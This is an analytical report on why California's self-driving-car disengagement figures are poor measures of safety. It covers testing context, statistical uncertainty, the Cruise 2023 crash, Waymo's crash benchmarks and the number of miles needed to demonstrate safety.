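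Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements in both September and October of 2017, so its low disengagement count may partly reflect what its drivers and engineers chose to count. The low count doesn't by itself show that Cruise had caught up or moved ahead.

A few years later, Waymo also began large-scale testing in San Francisco. In 2020 it drove just under 629,000 miles in California, with one disengagement every 29,945 miles, according to The Robot Report. The news site techyes reported 292 disengagements in 2021, or 0.126 per thousand miles, which is about one every 7,900 miles. Waymo's miles per disengagement had fallen by almost three-quarters in a year, while it greatly increased its testing.

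Harder streets may explain the entire drop between the two scores, though a reader with only the scores would think that the cars had become much worse. Waymo (2022) described driving more than 2.7 million autonomous miles in San Francisco, by day and night, from dense traffic on Masonic Avenue to Saturday-night crowds and road closures on Valencia Street. (The rate for 2021 implies only about 2.3 million miles in the whole state, so the two mileage figures probably cover different periods.) Waymo was also introducing new hardware and software at the time, and the annual totals cannot separate the effect of the new city from that of the new system.

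### What each test was for

Test drives also differ in purpose. Whatever the quality of the car, a company should expect many disengagements when it tests new software to find mistakes, seeks out situations that the car handles badly, or deliberately causes faults. It should expect very few when it repeats a familiar route to check that an update hasn't broken anything, or drives just to gather miles.

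Bosch, the German car parts maker, reported 598 disengagements in 1,454 miles in 2017, or one every 2.4 miles, compared with Waymo's one every 5,596. Bosch told Bigelow that its three cars in California were testing systems it did not plan to sell soon. It said the goal was "not to complete an endurance run" and that its engineers were concentrating on rare and difficult situations.

Starsky Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, explained in a HackerNoon article that some of its disengagements were unwanted but others were deliberate. Its engineers might take a truck outside its operational design domain to check that the system refused to drive there, or set up a failure to see whether the system responded properly. A successful test of this kind also produced a disengagement.

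Starsky might try a difficult new highway one week, with curves, construction and heavy traffic, and have several disengagements. The next week it might return to an easy, familiar route and have none. The company wrote that this drop could be progress or not, depending on the context. It also pointed out that a truck can log more than 1,100 miles just by driving Interstate 10 from Houston to Phoenix, which is surely easier than driving 1,100 miles in New York or San Francisco.

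Starsky still saw some use for miles per disengagement in comparing versions of its software or hardware internally, on runs under similar conditions. That use is sound because the route and purpose stay the same and only the system changes. Outsiders could not make such a comparison from the published reports.

Waymo has used the same reasoning to defend its numbers. In its 2016 filing, it wrote that its objective in testing was "not to minimize disengagements" but to gather as much data as it safely could. Waymo (2019) wrote that a lower rate showed its cars were getting better at handling a wide variety of situations. It also called disengagements that came with new territory or new skills "actually a good thing", because each one revealed a problem that engineers could solve.

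A company can reasonably attribute a falling disengagement rate to a better car, or a rising one to more ambitious tests. But if it uses both explanations, it can present any result as progress. To show which explanation is right, the company would have to say beforehand which miles are exploratory and which repeat earlier driving, and then report them separately.

California's original rule required companies to state whether a disengagement "was the result of a planned test". In 2016, Waymo answered that all 124 of its disengagements had occurred during planned testing. This was literally true, since all of its driving under the permit was testing, but readers could not tell from it which disengagements the engineers had provoked.

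### Miles driven in other states

Waymo's cars drove nearly 2 million autonomous miles in the United States in 2017, according to the company's *The world’s longest and toughest ongoing driving test* (2018). Its California report covered 352,545 of them, or about 18 percent. Waymo's California mileage had fallen 45 percent from the year before, while its national mileage had doubled, because it was moving much of its testing to Phoenix, where it planned to open a ride service. Waymo said at the time that the annual reports no longer reflected its whole testing program, according to The Robot Report. In 2018 it drove about 6 million miles nationally, roughly a fifth of them in California.

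Many teams did most of their testing outside California, as Robohub had noted about the previous year's reports. Arizona, Nevada and Michigan did not require disengagement reports, so the public had no comparable figures for those states. A company that tried out new software in Phoenix and brought it to California only once it worked would have a better disengagement rate in California than overall, while a company that did the reverse would have a worse one. The filings do not show which companies did either.

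### Tesla's zeros

Tesla has talked about self-driving cars more than almost any other company, but it barely appears in the California reports. For the 2025 reporting year it reported zero autonomous miles for the sixth year in a row, according to Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). Its total since 2016 is 562 miles.

Tesla drove nearly all of its reported autonomous test miles in California in 2016, using four prototypes. Electrek, citing its own sources, reported that the company did this mainly to film demonstrations of its new hardware. Tesla reported no testing for 2017 or 2018. In 2019 it drove 12.2 miles for another demonstration and reported no disengagements. It reported no test miles from 2020 to 2025. Miles per disengagement therefore can't be calculated for nine of the ten reporting years from 2016 to 2025, because Tesla had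 no miles in eight of them and no disengagements in 2019.

Meanwhile, Tesla was developing its software in ways the reporting rule didn't cover. In a letter to the DMV about its 2017 testing, it said it worked in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads around the world. *Tesla letter reveals how customer-owned cars test AV tech in shadow mode* (Evans, 2018) reported that it also used its customers' cars. In shadow mode, a human drives while the software computes what it would do, and Tesla compares its choices with the driver's. Because the software never controls the car, no takeover can occur.

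Tesla sells a feature called "Full Self-Driving" that steers and brakes the car, but customers have to supervise it. California treats it as driver assistance, so those miles are missing from the reports. The California DMV adopted a judge's conclusion that Tesla's names for its driver-assistance features were misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). Tesla called the ride service it opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in July 2025 a "robotaxi" service, but it uses the same kind of software with a human driver, so its trips are missing too.

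In early December 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether this includes supervised driving. Either way, the 562 miles in the California record are far too few to judge Tesla's system. Readers who rank companies by their filings have to leave out Tesla, one of the companies people most want to know about.

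### When testing became a service

Autonomous driving in California was growing quickly even as the test miles companies reported fell by half, from 9,068,861 in the 2023 reporting year to 4,498,066 in 2024. *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), a report by San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA), cites state data showing that passenger trips in autonomous vehicles in the city rose from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024.

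SFCTA writes that the fall in test miles was "likely due to a further shift in Waymo's operations from testing to deployment", where the reporting duty did not apply. That shift appears to explain less than half of the fall, based on the company figures in The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). Cruise drove 2,064,728 test miles without a safety driver in the 2023 reporting year and 583,624 with one. It lost its permits for driverless vehicles in October 2023, after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its driverless miles make up 45 percent of the statewide fall, and its total test miles make up 58 percent. That leaves a net fall of about 1.9 million miles for Waymo and everyone else, including nine companies that the California DMV said had stopped testing and left the program.

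Waymo's shift is much clearer in the miles missing from the disengagement reports. IIHS, a research institute funded by auto insurers, cites Waymo's own figures of 13.5 million miles in San Francisco and 5.03 million in Los Angeles driven without a human driver in 2024. All companies in California together reported 552,895 driverless test miles for roughly the same year, so at least 97 percent of Waymo's driverless miles in those two cities must have been outside the reports.

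A company moves a car and a district into paid service, and so out of the reports, when it trusts the system to work there without anyone at the wheel. The driving that remains in the reports is what the company isn't yet ready to charge for. It involves new vehicles, new neighborhoods and new software, usually with a safety driver.

A company's reported rate can therefore stay flat, or even get worse, while its system improves, because each success moves out of the data and something harder takes its place. Waymo had one disengagement every 17,311 miles in 2023 and one every 19,234 in 2025. On its face, this is an 11 percent improvement in two years. But the cars had to cope with different tasks in the two years, and the figures say almost nothing about the service that most passengers were using. (Waymo's crash record in that service is a separate source of evidence.)

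Driverless testing also causes a problem for the formula, because a car without a safety driver to take over has fewer chances per mile for a disengagement. The Robot Report evidently left driverless miles out of its figure for Waymo, 17,311 miles per disengagement, which is 3,669,962 miles with a safety driver divided by 212 disengagements. Adding Waymo's 1,188,928 driverless test miles, with the same number of disengagements, would have raised the figure by almost a third, to about 22,900.

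Other rankings may also be based only on miles with a safety driver, even if they are not labeled that way. The miles that Consumer Watchdog listed for Waymo, Zoox and Nuro in 2025 add up to about 4.7 million, while the California DMV counted more than 9 million for all companies. The group may have left out driverless miles, or other companies may have driven the rest. The DMV's 2025 total was about as high as its 2023 total, but the kind of driving must have differed, because Cruise was gone and much of Waymo's driving was in paid service.

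### Mapping takeovers by place and time

In *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020), Paz, Lai and colleagues at the University of California San Diego proposed a way to restore some of the lost context. They equipped a small electric vehicle to drive itself and used it to deliver mail on campus in the summer and fall of 2019. It made 24 round trips to one college and 29 to another, each about a mile long, and covered 89.9 kilometers (56 miles) in autonomous mode in 6.9 hours.

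A logging device on the vehicle recorded its position, its speed and whether autonomous mode was on, all with exact times. The team could therefore calculate the average distance and time between takeovers, which it called interventions, and how long the human drove after each one. The same safety driver made every takeover, so differences between drivers could not affect the results.

| Period | Distance between takeovers | Time between takeovers | Distance driven by the human each time |
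|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summer 2019 | 414 m | 114 s | 24 m |
| Fall 2019 | 283 m | 84 s | 19 m |
| Both | 380 m | 106 s | 23 m |

The distance between takeovers dropped by almost a third in the fall. Paz and colleagues attribute this to students moving in and starting classes, which put many more pedestrians and vehicles on the same routes. An annual report would have contained only the combined figure. A reader who had both seasonal figures but didn't know the term dates might have thought the software had become worse.

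The drop was smaller when measured by time, about 26 percent, because the vehicle also drove more slowly in the fall. A slow car spends longer on each mile and meets more people along the way, so crowded places look somewhat worse when measured by distance than by time. The California form had no field for hours.

The team then marked the takeovers on what it called an intervention map. It divided the campus into a grid, counted the takeovers in each cell, and divided each count by the highest one to get a value between 0 and 1 that it could show as a color. It also sorted the roads into four types: freeways, regular roads with marked lanes, private test roads, and "dynamic" roads such as alleys and pedestrian walkways, where people and vehicles mix without lanes. The routes to the two colleges were similar in length, but dynamic roads made up 22 percent of the first and 58 percent of the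 second.

Most takeovers happened around intersections, construction sites and the dynamic stretches. On one walkway the vehicle had to pass between metal posts with about 11 centimeters to spare on each side, and the safety driver often took over there. Those takeovers make the whole system look less capable in an overall average, but a map shows that they happened at one narrow gap. Engineers can deal with that gap, and another company's cars might never have to pass through it.

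Applying the method in California would fix the comparison between Companies A and B. If each company reported both miles and disengagements by place and road type, readers could compare suburb with suburb and city with city, or recalculate both companies' totals for the same mix of roads. Time stamps would also let readers separate night from rush hour and one season from another. Paz and colleagues wanted companies to share such data through an open online tool.

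Dividing each map cell's takeover count by the highest count shows where takeovers happened most often, but a cell that the vehicle crosses a hundred times will have more takeovers than an equally difficult cell that it crosses once. Finding the difficult places requires dividing each cell's count by the distance or time driven there. The team's logs contained the data needed for this, and the paper says the maps can help estimate such local rates, but its results table gives rates only by season, not by type of road.

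Small numbers would also limit the method. The published averages imply about 235 takeovers in all, which is plenty for one overall rate but leaves few for each cell of a grid. Zoox had 20 disengagements in 1.2 million miles in 2025, so almost every cell of its map would have been empty.

A map would also not resolve which takeovers to count. The San Diego logger recorded every switch out of autonomous mode, including those at the metal posts, but a company with a narrower definition could leave those at the posts off its map.

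## What miles per disengagement can say about crash risk

Zoox reported 20 disengagements in 2025, which is too few to make a useful map and few enough that chance could noticeably change the total. If the company had driven the same 1,213,646 miles again on the same streets with the same cars and drivers, it might easily have reported 15 disengagements, or 27. It would then have averaged about 81,000 or 45,000 miles per disengagement instead of 60,682.

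### Sampling error

Statisticians usually estimate the effect of luck on such counts with the Poisson model. It assumes that every mile carries the same small chance of a disengagement, and that one disengagement makes the next neither more nor less likely. If a company can expect m disengagements over its miles, the probability that it has exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

In this model, a count typically differs from its expected value, m, by about the square root of m. If 20 disengagements are expected, the typical difference is four or five, more than a fifth of the expected number. If 244 are expected, it is about 16, or 6 percent.

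A 95 percent interval contains every value of m that fits the reported count reasonably well. For Zoox it runs from 12.2, where a count of 20 or more would have only a 2.5 percent chance, to 30.9, where a count of 20 or fewer would. Dividing Zoox's miles by those two values turns the interval into miles per disengagement. The same calculation for all three companies, using the 2025 figures that Consumer Watchdog took from the filings, gives:

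| | Zoox | Waymo | Nuro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Autonomous miles | 1,213,646 | 3,346,709 | 157,561 |
| Disengagements | 20 | 174 | 244 |
| Miles per disengagement | 60,682 | 19,234 | 646 |
| 95 percent interval | 39,000 to 99,000 | 16,600 to 22,400 | 570 to 735 |
| Disengagements per million miles | 16 | 52 | 1,549 |

The intervals are far apart. If Zoox and Waymo had had the same underlying rate, Zoox could have expected about 52 of their combined 194 disengagements, because it drove 27 percent of the miles. The chance of it having 20 or fewer would have been below one in a million. Luck therefore doesn't explain how Consumer Watchdog's press release ranked the three companies. But the intervals account only for luck. The calculation would be the same if Zoox had left half of its precautionary takeovers out of its report, or had driven only on easy streets.

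The gaps between the companies look different in the last row of the table than in miles per disengagement, where Zoox is about 41,000 ahead of Waymo and Waymo only about 19,000 ahead of Nuro. Per million miles, Waymo had 36 more disengagements than Zoox, while Nuro had almost 1,500 more than Waymo. Waymo warns of the same illusion with crashes, using an example from a checklist for crash studies. An increase of 250,000 miles per crash removes a quarter of the crashes if the starting point is 750,000, but half if it is 250,000.

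Real disengagements also don't fit the Poisson model perfectly. One road closure on a regular route, or one faulty software release, can cause a dozen disengagements in a week, and such clusters make the true uncertainty larger than the calculated one. The rate also changes from year to year. Nuro had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024, or one every 2,044 miles, with an interval of about 1,700 to 2,500. That interval was fair for 2024 but no use for predicting the following year, when Nuro had one disengagement every 646 miles.

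Miles per disengagement is undefined for a company with no disengagements, but the model still gives an upper limit on the company's disengagement rate. With no events in n miles, the data rule out rates above about 3 ÷ n per mile at 95 percent confidence. Tesla drove 12.2 miles without a disengagement in 2019, which rules out only rates above about one every four miles.

### What a disengagement count is made of

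Suppose that a company drove so many miles that luck no longer mattered. Its disengagement rate would still combine two very different things, takeovers that prevented a crash and takeovers that didn't. A simple model separates them:

reported rate = r(hc + p)

- h is the rate of situations that would end in a crash without a takeover.
- c is the share of those situations in which the safety driver takes over in time.
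- p is the rate of precautionary takeovers.
- r is the share of all these takeovers that the company reports.

For a car about to lose its safety driver, h matters most. The filings contain only the left-hand side of the equation. Two invented companies whose drivers catch everything and who report everything, so that c and r both equal 1, show how badly the reported rate can mislead:

| Per million miles | Company A | Company B |
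|---|---:|---:|
| Situations that would end in a crash (h) | 2 | 10 |
| Precautionary takeovers (p) | 98 | 10 |
| Reported disengagements | 100 | 20 |
| Miles per disengagement | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Crashes without a driver | 2 | 10 |

B drives five times as many miles per disengagement as A, but without drivers B's cars would crash five times as often as A's. A's cautious drivers produce nearly all of its disengagements.

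The other two quantities can distort the score just as much. If B's drivers became less attentive and caught only nine of the ten dangerous situations, B would report 19 disengagements per million miles instead of 20. Its score would rise to about 52,600, but it would have one crash per million test miles instead of none. If A began to report only half of its takeovers, its score would double with no change on the road.

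In the model, h can't be higher than the reported rate if drivers catch nearly everything and the company reports nearly everything, because p can't be negative. For Waymo in 2025, that would limit situations that would end in a crash to about 52 per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. But the limit of 52 covers collisions of every kind, from a scraped bumper to a death, so it is compatible with a car much safer or much more dangerous than a human driver.

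In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) compared the best disengagement rate of 2019, 76 per million miles, with an estimated 4.7 crashes per million miles for cars across the United States. They wrote that, on the face of it, a required disengagement rate proportional to the human crash rate might soon be feasible, but warned that too many other factors affect the disengagement rate. They added that the filings probably underrepresent sensor failures, because another part of the system may compensate for a failure, or nobody may notice it.

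A company could narrow the range by estimating how many of its takeovers prevented a crash. The 13 contacts that Google's simulations predicted were 4 percent of all disengagements in its first report and 19 percent of those initiated by drivers. Applying those shares to Waymo's 2025 rate would give about two or ten prevented collisions per million miles, but there is no good reason to think either share still held a decade later.

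### Why the trend is hard to extrapolate

In the examples so far, the share of situations that drivers caught changed independently of the car. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that changes in the car cause this share to change. As the software improves, drivers see fewer failures. Their attention may drift, so they notice danger later or not at all, and they may trust the car more, so they are slower to believe it needs help. If engineers fix the common and obvious faults first, the remaining ones may also be harder for a person to spot in time.

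With invented numbers, two years of a testing program might look like this:

| Per million miles | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Situations that would end in a crash (h) | 10 | 5 |
| Share that drivers catch (c) | 95% | 80% |
| Precautionary takeovers (p) | 40 | 15 |
| Reported disengagements | 49.5 | 19 |
| Miles per disengagement | about 20,200 | about 52,600 |
| Crashes during testing | 0.5 | 1 |

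The car has become twice as safe on its own, but crashes during testing have doubled. Miles per disengagement has risen by 160 percent, mostly because drivers no longer take over as a precaution. Anyone who extrapolated that trend to a third year would be predicting the drivers' behavior as much as the car's.

There is only weak field evidence that drivers become less vigilant over time. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Dixit, Chand and Nair used the first year of filings, in which Google and Mercedes-Benz gave the exact time between the car's alert and the driver's takeover. It averaged about 0.83 seconds at both companies. Reaction times rose with the miles a company had accumulated, which the researchers attribute to growing trust. But the correlations were only 0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz, so accumulated miles account for less than 3 percent of the variation. These times also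 begin with an alert, and it is more dangerous when the car gives none and the driver has to notice the problem alone.

Drivers who learn a car's limits also distort the trend. *A Crash Injury Model Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2021) points out that they may take over before the software detects a fault. Automated disengagements then become rarer, as they did in Google's filings up to 2019, but the same failures are counted as driver disengagements instead. The researchers expect that the decline reflects partly this shift and partly real improvement, and conclude that fewer automated disengagements don't necessarily mean better technology.

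Zhao and colleagues also object that, even with perfectly attentive drivers, a falling average disengagement rate wouldn't mean that every software update was an improvement. An update can make a car much worse, and a model fitted to past data can't reflect this until the new version begins to fail. The version whose safety matters is the newest, which has the fewest miles.

Zhao and colleagues see some value in disengagement data. Many disengagements are near misses, and studying them helps engineers correct faults before they cause accidents. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues used 51 months of Waymo's disengagements to fit reliability growth models, which describe how software failures become rarer as developers fix faults. They consider the resulting forecasts useful for planning road tests. To use such a forecast as evidence of safety, a company would first have to remove needless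 takeovers from its logs and add the dangerous situations that nobody noticed. It would also need a sound argument that no update makes the car worse. Simulation and repeated tests of old problems might provide some support for that argument, but Zhao and colleagues think it might prove infeasible.

### Models fitted to the filings

Other researchers have been more willing to treat disengagements as a measure of reliability. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the filings as one of the most reliable public long-term sources on how reliable autonomous driving systems are. The filings do cover more years and companies than most alternatives.

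The most careful attempt to model disengagements is *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles*, in which Hong, Min and colleagues analyzed data from four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. In their Poisson model, a car's expected number of disengagements on a given day is the miles it drove multiplied by a baseline rate. All of a company's cars share this rate, which can change from day to day. They estimated it with three standard curves from software engineering and with a flexible curve that can follow almost any shape.

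| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated trend per 1,000 miles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710,136 | 0.083 | from about 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,278,661 | 0.120 | from about 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,871 | 0.225 | from about 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 58 | 97,780 | 0.593 | constant at about 0.6 |

Three of the four companies improved over the two years, and Cruise caught up with Waymo. The estimated hundredfold improvement at Pony AI, another developer of self-driving technology, has wide uncertainty because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little. The researchers found no sign that some of a company's cars were more prone to disengagements than others.

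Hong and colleagues' model accounts for the number of miles driven but not for the type of road or the speed, which they would have liked to include. It therefore treats a mile on a freeway like a mile downtown. It also spreads each month's mileage evenly over the days. Hong and colleagues assume, but do not show, that a lower disengagement rate indicates a more reliable system. Their curves describe well how often companies reported disengagements, but they don't include crash data.

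A curve that fits past disengagements well can still predict later ones poorly, as Zoox's record shows. At its constant rate of 0.593 per thousand miles, Zoox would have had about 720 disengagements over its 2025 mileage, but it reported 20. Nobody proposed extending the curve by six years, but the data up to 2019 showed no sign of the change.

Results also conflict on whether the system initiates a larger share of disengagements as testing matures. *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California* summarizes a model in which each additional month of testing raised by 0.014 the probability that the system, rather than the driver, initiated the disengagement. In Google's filings, the system's share fell. Both results may be right for the companies they cover, but if so, neither shows how the technology develops in general.

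### Whether disengagements track crashes

The obvious test would be whether crashes are rarer when disengagements are rarer, either across companies or over time at one company. Researchers have mostly tested things that are easier to measure instead.

Dixit, Chand and Nair found a correlation of 0.73 between a company's monthly autonomous miles and its monthly accidents over the first reporting period. For Google alone, which had nine of the ten accidents, the correlation was 0.49, with a p-value of 0.065, just short of the usual standard for significance. Cumulative miles and cumulative accidents had a correlation of 0.98, but that figure is nearly meaningless because two totals that can only grow will almost always be correlated. The results support the expectation that cars have more accidents when they drive more. Dixit and colleagues didn't test whether months with many disengagements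 also had many accidents.

Another approach is to count how often a disengagement comes with an accident. Ward cites an earlier study that found one accident for every 178 disengagements. But this ratio depends on what companies choose to report, and it varies too much for anyone to estimate a company's crashes from its disengagements. The 159,840 disengagements that Boggs, Arvin and Khattak started with came with 124 crashes, according to Khan and colleagues, or one for every 1,289 disengagements. Without the two testers whose reports Boggs and colleagues discarded, the ratio would be around one in 100, if those testers had none of the crashes.

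The crashes themselves suggest why the link is loose. *A Crash Injury Model Involving Autonomous Vehicle* covers 259 crash reports from October 2014 to June 2020. In 160 of them, one vehicle ran into the back of another, and in 103 of those the test car was driving itself and was not at fault. In all 259 reports, the researchers found only two crashes in which a car in autonomous mode was to blame. A car that another driver hits from behind at a red light may have had no failure at all, and its safety driver usually has no reason to take over. Such crashes add to the crash rate and leave the disengagement rate alone. (They are not necessarily pure bad luck. The researchers suspect that human drivers can't react fast enough to cars that brake so promptly.)

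*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* examined 41 disengagements that were followed by a crash. Drivers initiated 19 as a precaution, 16 were reactions to a reckless road user nearby, and none resulted from a fault in the car's perception, hardware or software. Drivers may have caught such faults in time, so their absence here doesn't show that they are harmless. Faults caught in time would appear among the thousands of disengagements without a crash.

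*Exploratory Investigation of Disengagements and Crashes in Autonomous Vehicles Under Mixed Traffic* found an association that supports this reading. The researchers sorted events in the California data into disengagements with a crash, disengagements without one, and crashes without a disengagement. They modeled which circumstances made each outcome more likely, allowing for hidden factors that might influence both disengagements and crashes. Software failures and the actions of other road users made a disengagement without a crash more likely. The researchers concluded that disengagements are part of how autonomous vehicles drive safely, and that current technology may need to alert the driver to avoid certain failures.

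This is useful evidence that takeovers work. It is also a reason not to count every disengagement against the car, because a system that hands over promptly may have more disengagements and fewer crashes. But all three outcomes in the model are reported events, and it leaves out the miles on which nothing happened, so it can't show whether a company with twice the disengagement rate has a higher crash rate.

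Even with perfect data, it would be hard to test whether disengagement rates predict crash rates. Crashes during testing depend on the safety driver's skill as well as the car's, so the best test would compare each company's disengagement rate with its crash rate after it removes the drivers. But only a few companies have driven far in California without anyone at the wheel, and a correlation among three or four companies would prove very little.

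### Cruise's record and its 2023 crash

Cruise, one of those few companies, reported 27 disengagements in 770,049 miles for 2020 (one every 28,520 miles), 21 in 876,105 miles for 2021 (one every 41,719), and 9 in 863,111 miles for 2022 (one every 95,901), all with safety drivers. Because nine is a small count, the 95 percent interval for 2022 is wide, from about 50,000 to 210,000 miles per disengagement. Even the low end is well above Waymo's figure for 2025, and Cruise did much of this driving in San Francisco.

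On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

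One crash doesn't show that Cruise's cars injured people more often than human drivers do, or that the company's disengagement figures were false. Cruise drove 2,064,728 driverless test miles in that reporting year, not counting its paid service. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the parts of San Francisco where its cars operate have 0.39 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about 0.8 such crashes over the distance Cruise drove, so they might well have had one too.

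Cruise's case shows that a company can report an excellent disengagement rate while its cars have a dangerous flaw in how they behave after a collision. The disengagement count had almost no chance of revealing that flaw, which could matter only after a car hit a pedestrian. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a crash that injures a pedestrian only about once every 2.9 million miles, and Cruise's filings for 2020 to 2022 cover 2.5 million miles. If such a collision had happened during those tests, the safety driver would almost certainly have kept the car where it was, and the filing would have contained at most one more disengagement. The DMV also suspended Cruise over what the company had told the agency, which no count of takeovers or crashes could measure.

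### Crashes with nobody at the wheel

Once a car drives without a safety driver, the model no longer includes precautionary takeovers or the driver's alertness, and researchers can observe the crash rate directly. The difficulty is then finding a fair benchmark for that rate.

In 2016, Dixit, Chand and Nair compared the accident rate of Google's test cars, which still had safety drivers, with that of ordinary cars in California. Google's cars had one accident every 47,148 miles, while highway patrol data implied one every 2.07 million miles for ordinary cars, a 44-fold difference. But Google had to report every scrape on any kind of road, while the police figures covered only crashes on certain roads that came to the patrol's attention. The researchers also noted that the estimate for Google was based on very few accidents.

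Waymo has since built a comparison that addresses many of these problems. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company takes its crash data from the reports it must file under federal rules, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its human benchmark uses police crash records and traffic volumes from the same areas, and covers only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo serves, excluding freeways.

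Two adjustments make the comparison fairer. Waymo weights the benchmark by where its cars drive, since dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. The disengagement filings never made this correction for route mix possible. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles in the benchmark instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company that counts its own crashed cars has to compare its rate with the second figure. For the whole United States in 2022, the rates were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

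| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

There were only about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. If we take the benchmark as exact, the Poisson calculation used above for Zoox gives a reduction of between 85 and 99 percent, so chance can't explain it.

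The choice of benchmark affects the estimated reduction in crashes more than chance does. Police never hear of many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32 percent go unreported. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would still be large, at about 74 percent. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 90 percent in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates in the two cities are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.86.

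The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so Waymo is being compared with the actual mix of drivers and cars on the road rather than with an attentive person in a new vehicle. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the traffic data are annual averages, and the cities where it operates have hardly any snow. The results also combine several years in which the software changed. Waymo is assessing its own safety, but it publishes its mileage and the identification numbers of the crashes so that outsiders can repeat the calculation, and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed papers.

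The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. This difference makes sense because a car can avoid most intersection collisions by driving well, but has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

This combined evidence about safety is far stronger than any disengagement rate, and the remaining doubts are too small to reverse the result for injury crashes on these streets. Its main drawback is that a company can collect rider-only miles only after it has removed the driver, so the first decision to do that has to rest on other evidence.

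### How many miles a demonstration takes

Road testing alone can hardly fill that gap. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues retrace the calculation. If the chance of a fatality is p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. For 95 percent confidence, n has to be large enough that a car no better than a human would have at most a 5 percent chance of such a clean record:

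n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or about 3 ÷ p

American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which gives 275 million miles without a single death. Less severe crashes are more common, so the same formula asks for much less driving. With Waymo's benchmarks for the other outcomes, it gives:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
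| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

These are minimum distances, because a fleet that has any such crash needs to drive farther. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet with some deaths would need about 5 billion miles to show that its death rate is 20 percent lower than that of human drivers. Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles are enough for firm conclusions about injuries, but not about deaths alone. Nuro's 157,561 test miles in 2025 are too few for either. Human drivers would have had about 0.6 injury crashes over that distance, so having none would be only weak evidence that Nuro's cars are safer.

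Rates this small are easy to get wrong. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* assumes no deaths in Waymo's first 7.14 million passenger-only miles and gives an upper limit of about 0.42 deaths per 100 million miles, which would be below the human rate. The correct limit is 0.42 per million miles, or 42 per 100 million, almost 40 times the human rate.

Zhao and colleagues show how other evidence can reduce the number of test miles needed. Suppose that before road testing, engineers have good reason to be 90 percent confident that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, perhaps because a simple and thoroughly checked backup system can always stop it. Under the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with that starting point, they need 69 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If they begin with only 10 percent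 confidence, they need 476 million miles, more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

A software update can undo much of this. Suppose the old version has driven those 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers are 99 percent sure that the new version is no worse, it needs to drive about 19 million more miles. If they are only 80 percent sure, it needs to drive about 170 million, more than twice the old version's total.

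## How the figures became safety rankings and put pressure on testing

Most people who read about the annual filings saw a news story that ranked companies by miles per disengagement, usually with no confidence interval or adjustment for where the cars had driven.

### From the filings to a league table

Making such a list requires only dividing miles by disengagements and sorting the results. In *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, Crowe (2021) ranked the 29 companies that reported test miles for 2020. Waymo came first with 29,944.69 miles per disengagement and Cruise second with 28,520.34, while AutoX, a Chinese developer, was "a distant third" with 20,367.

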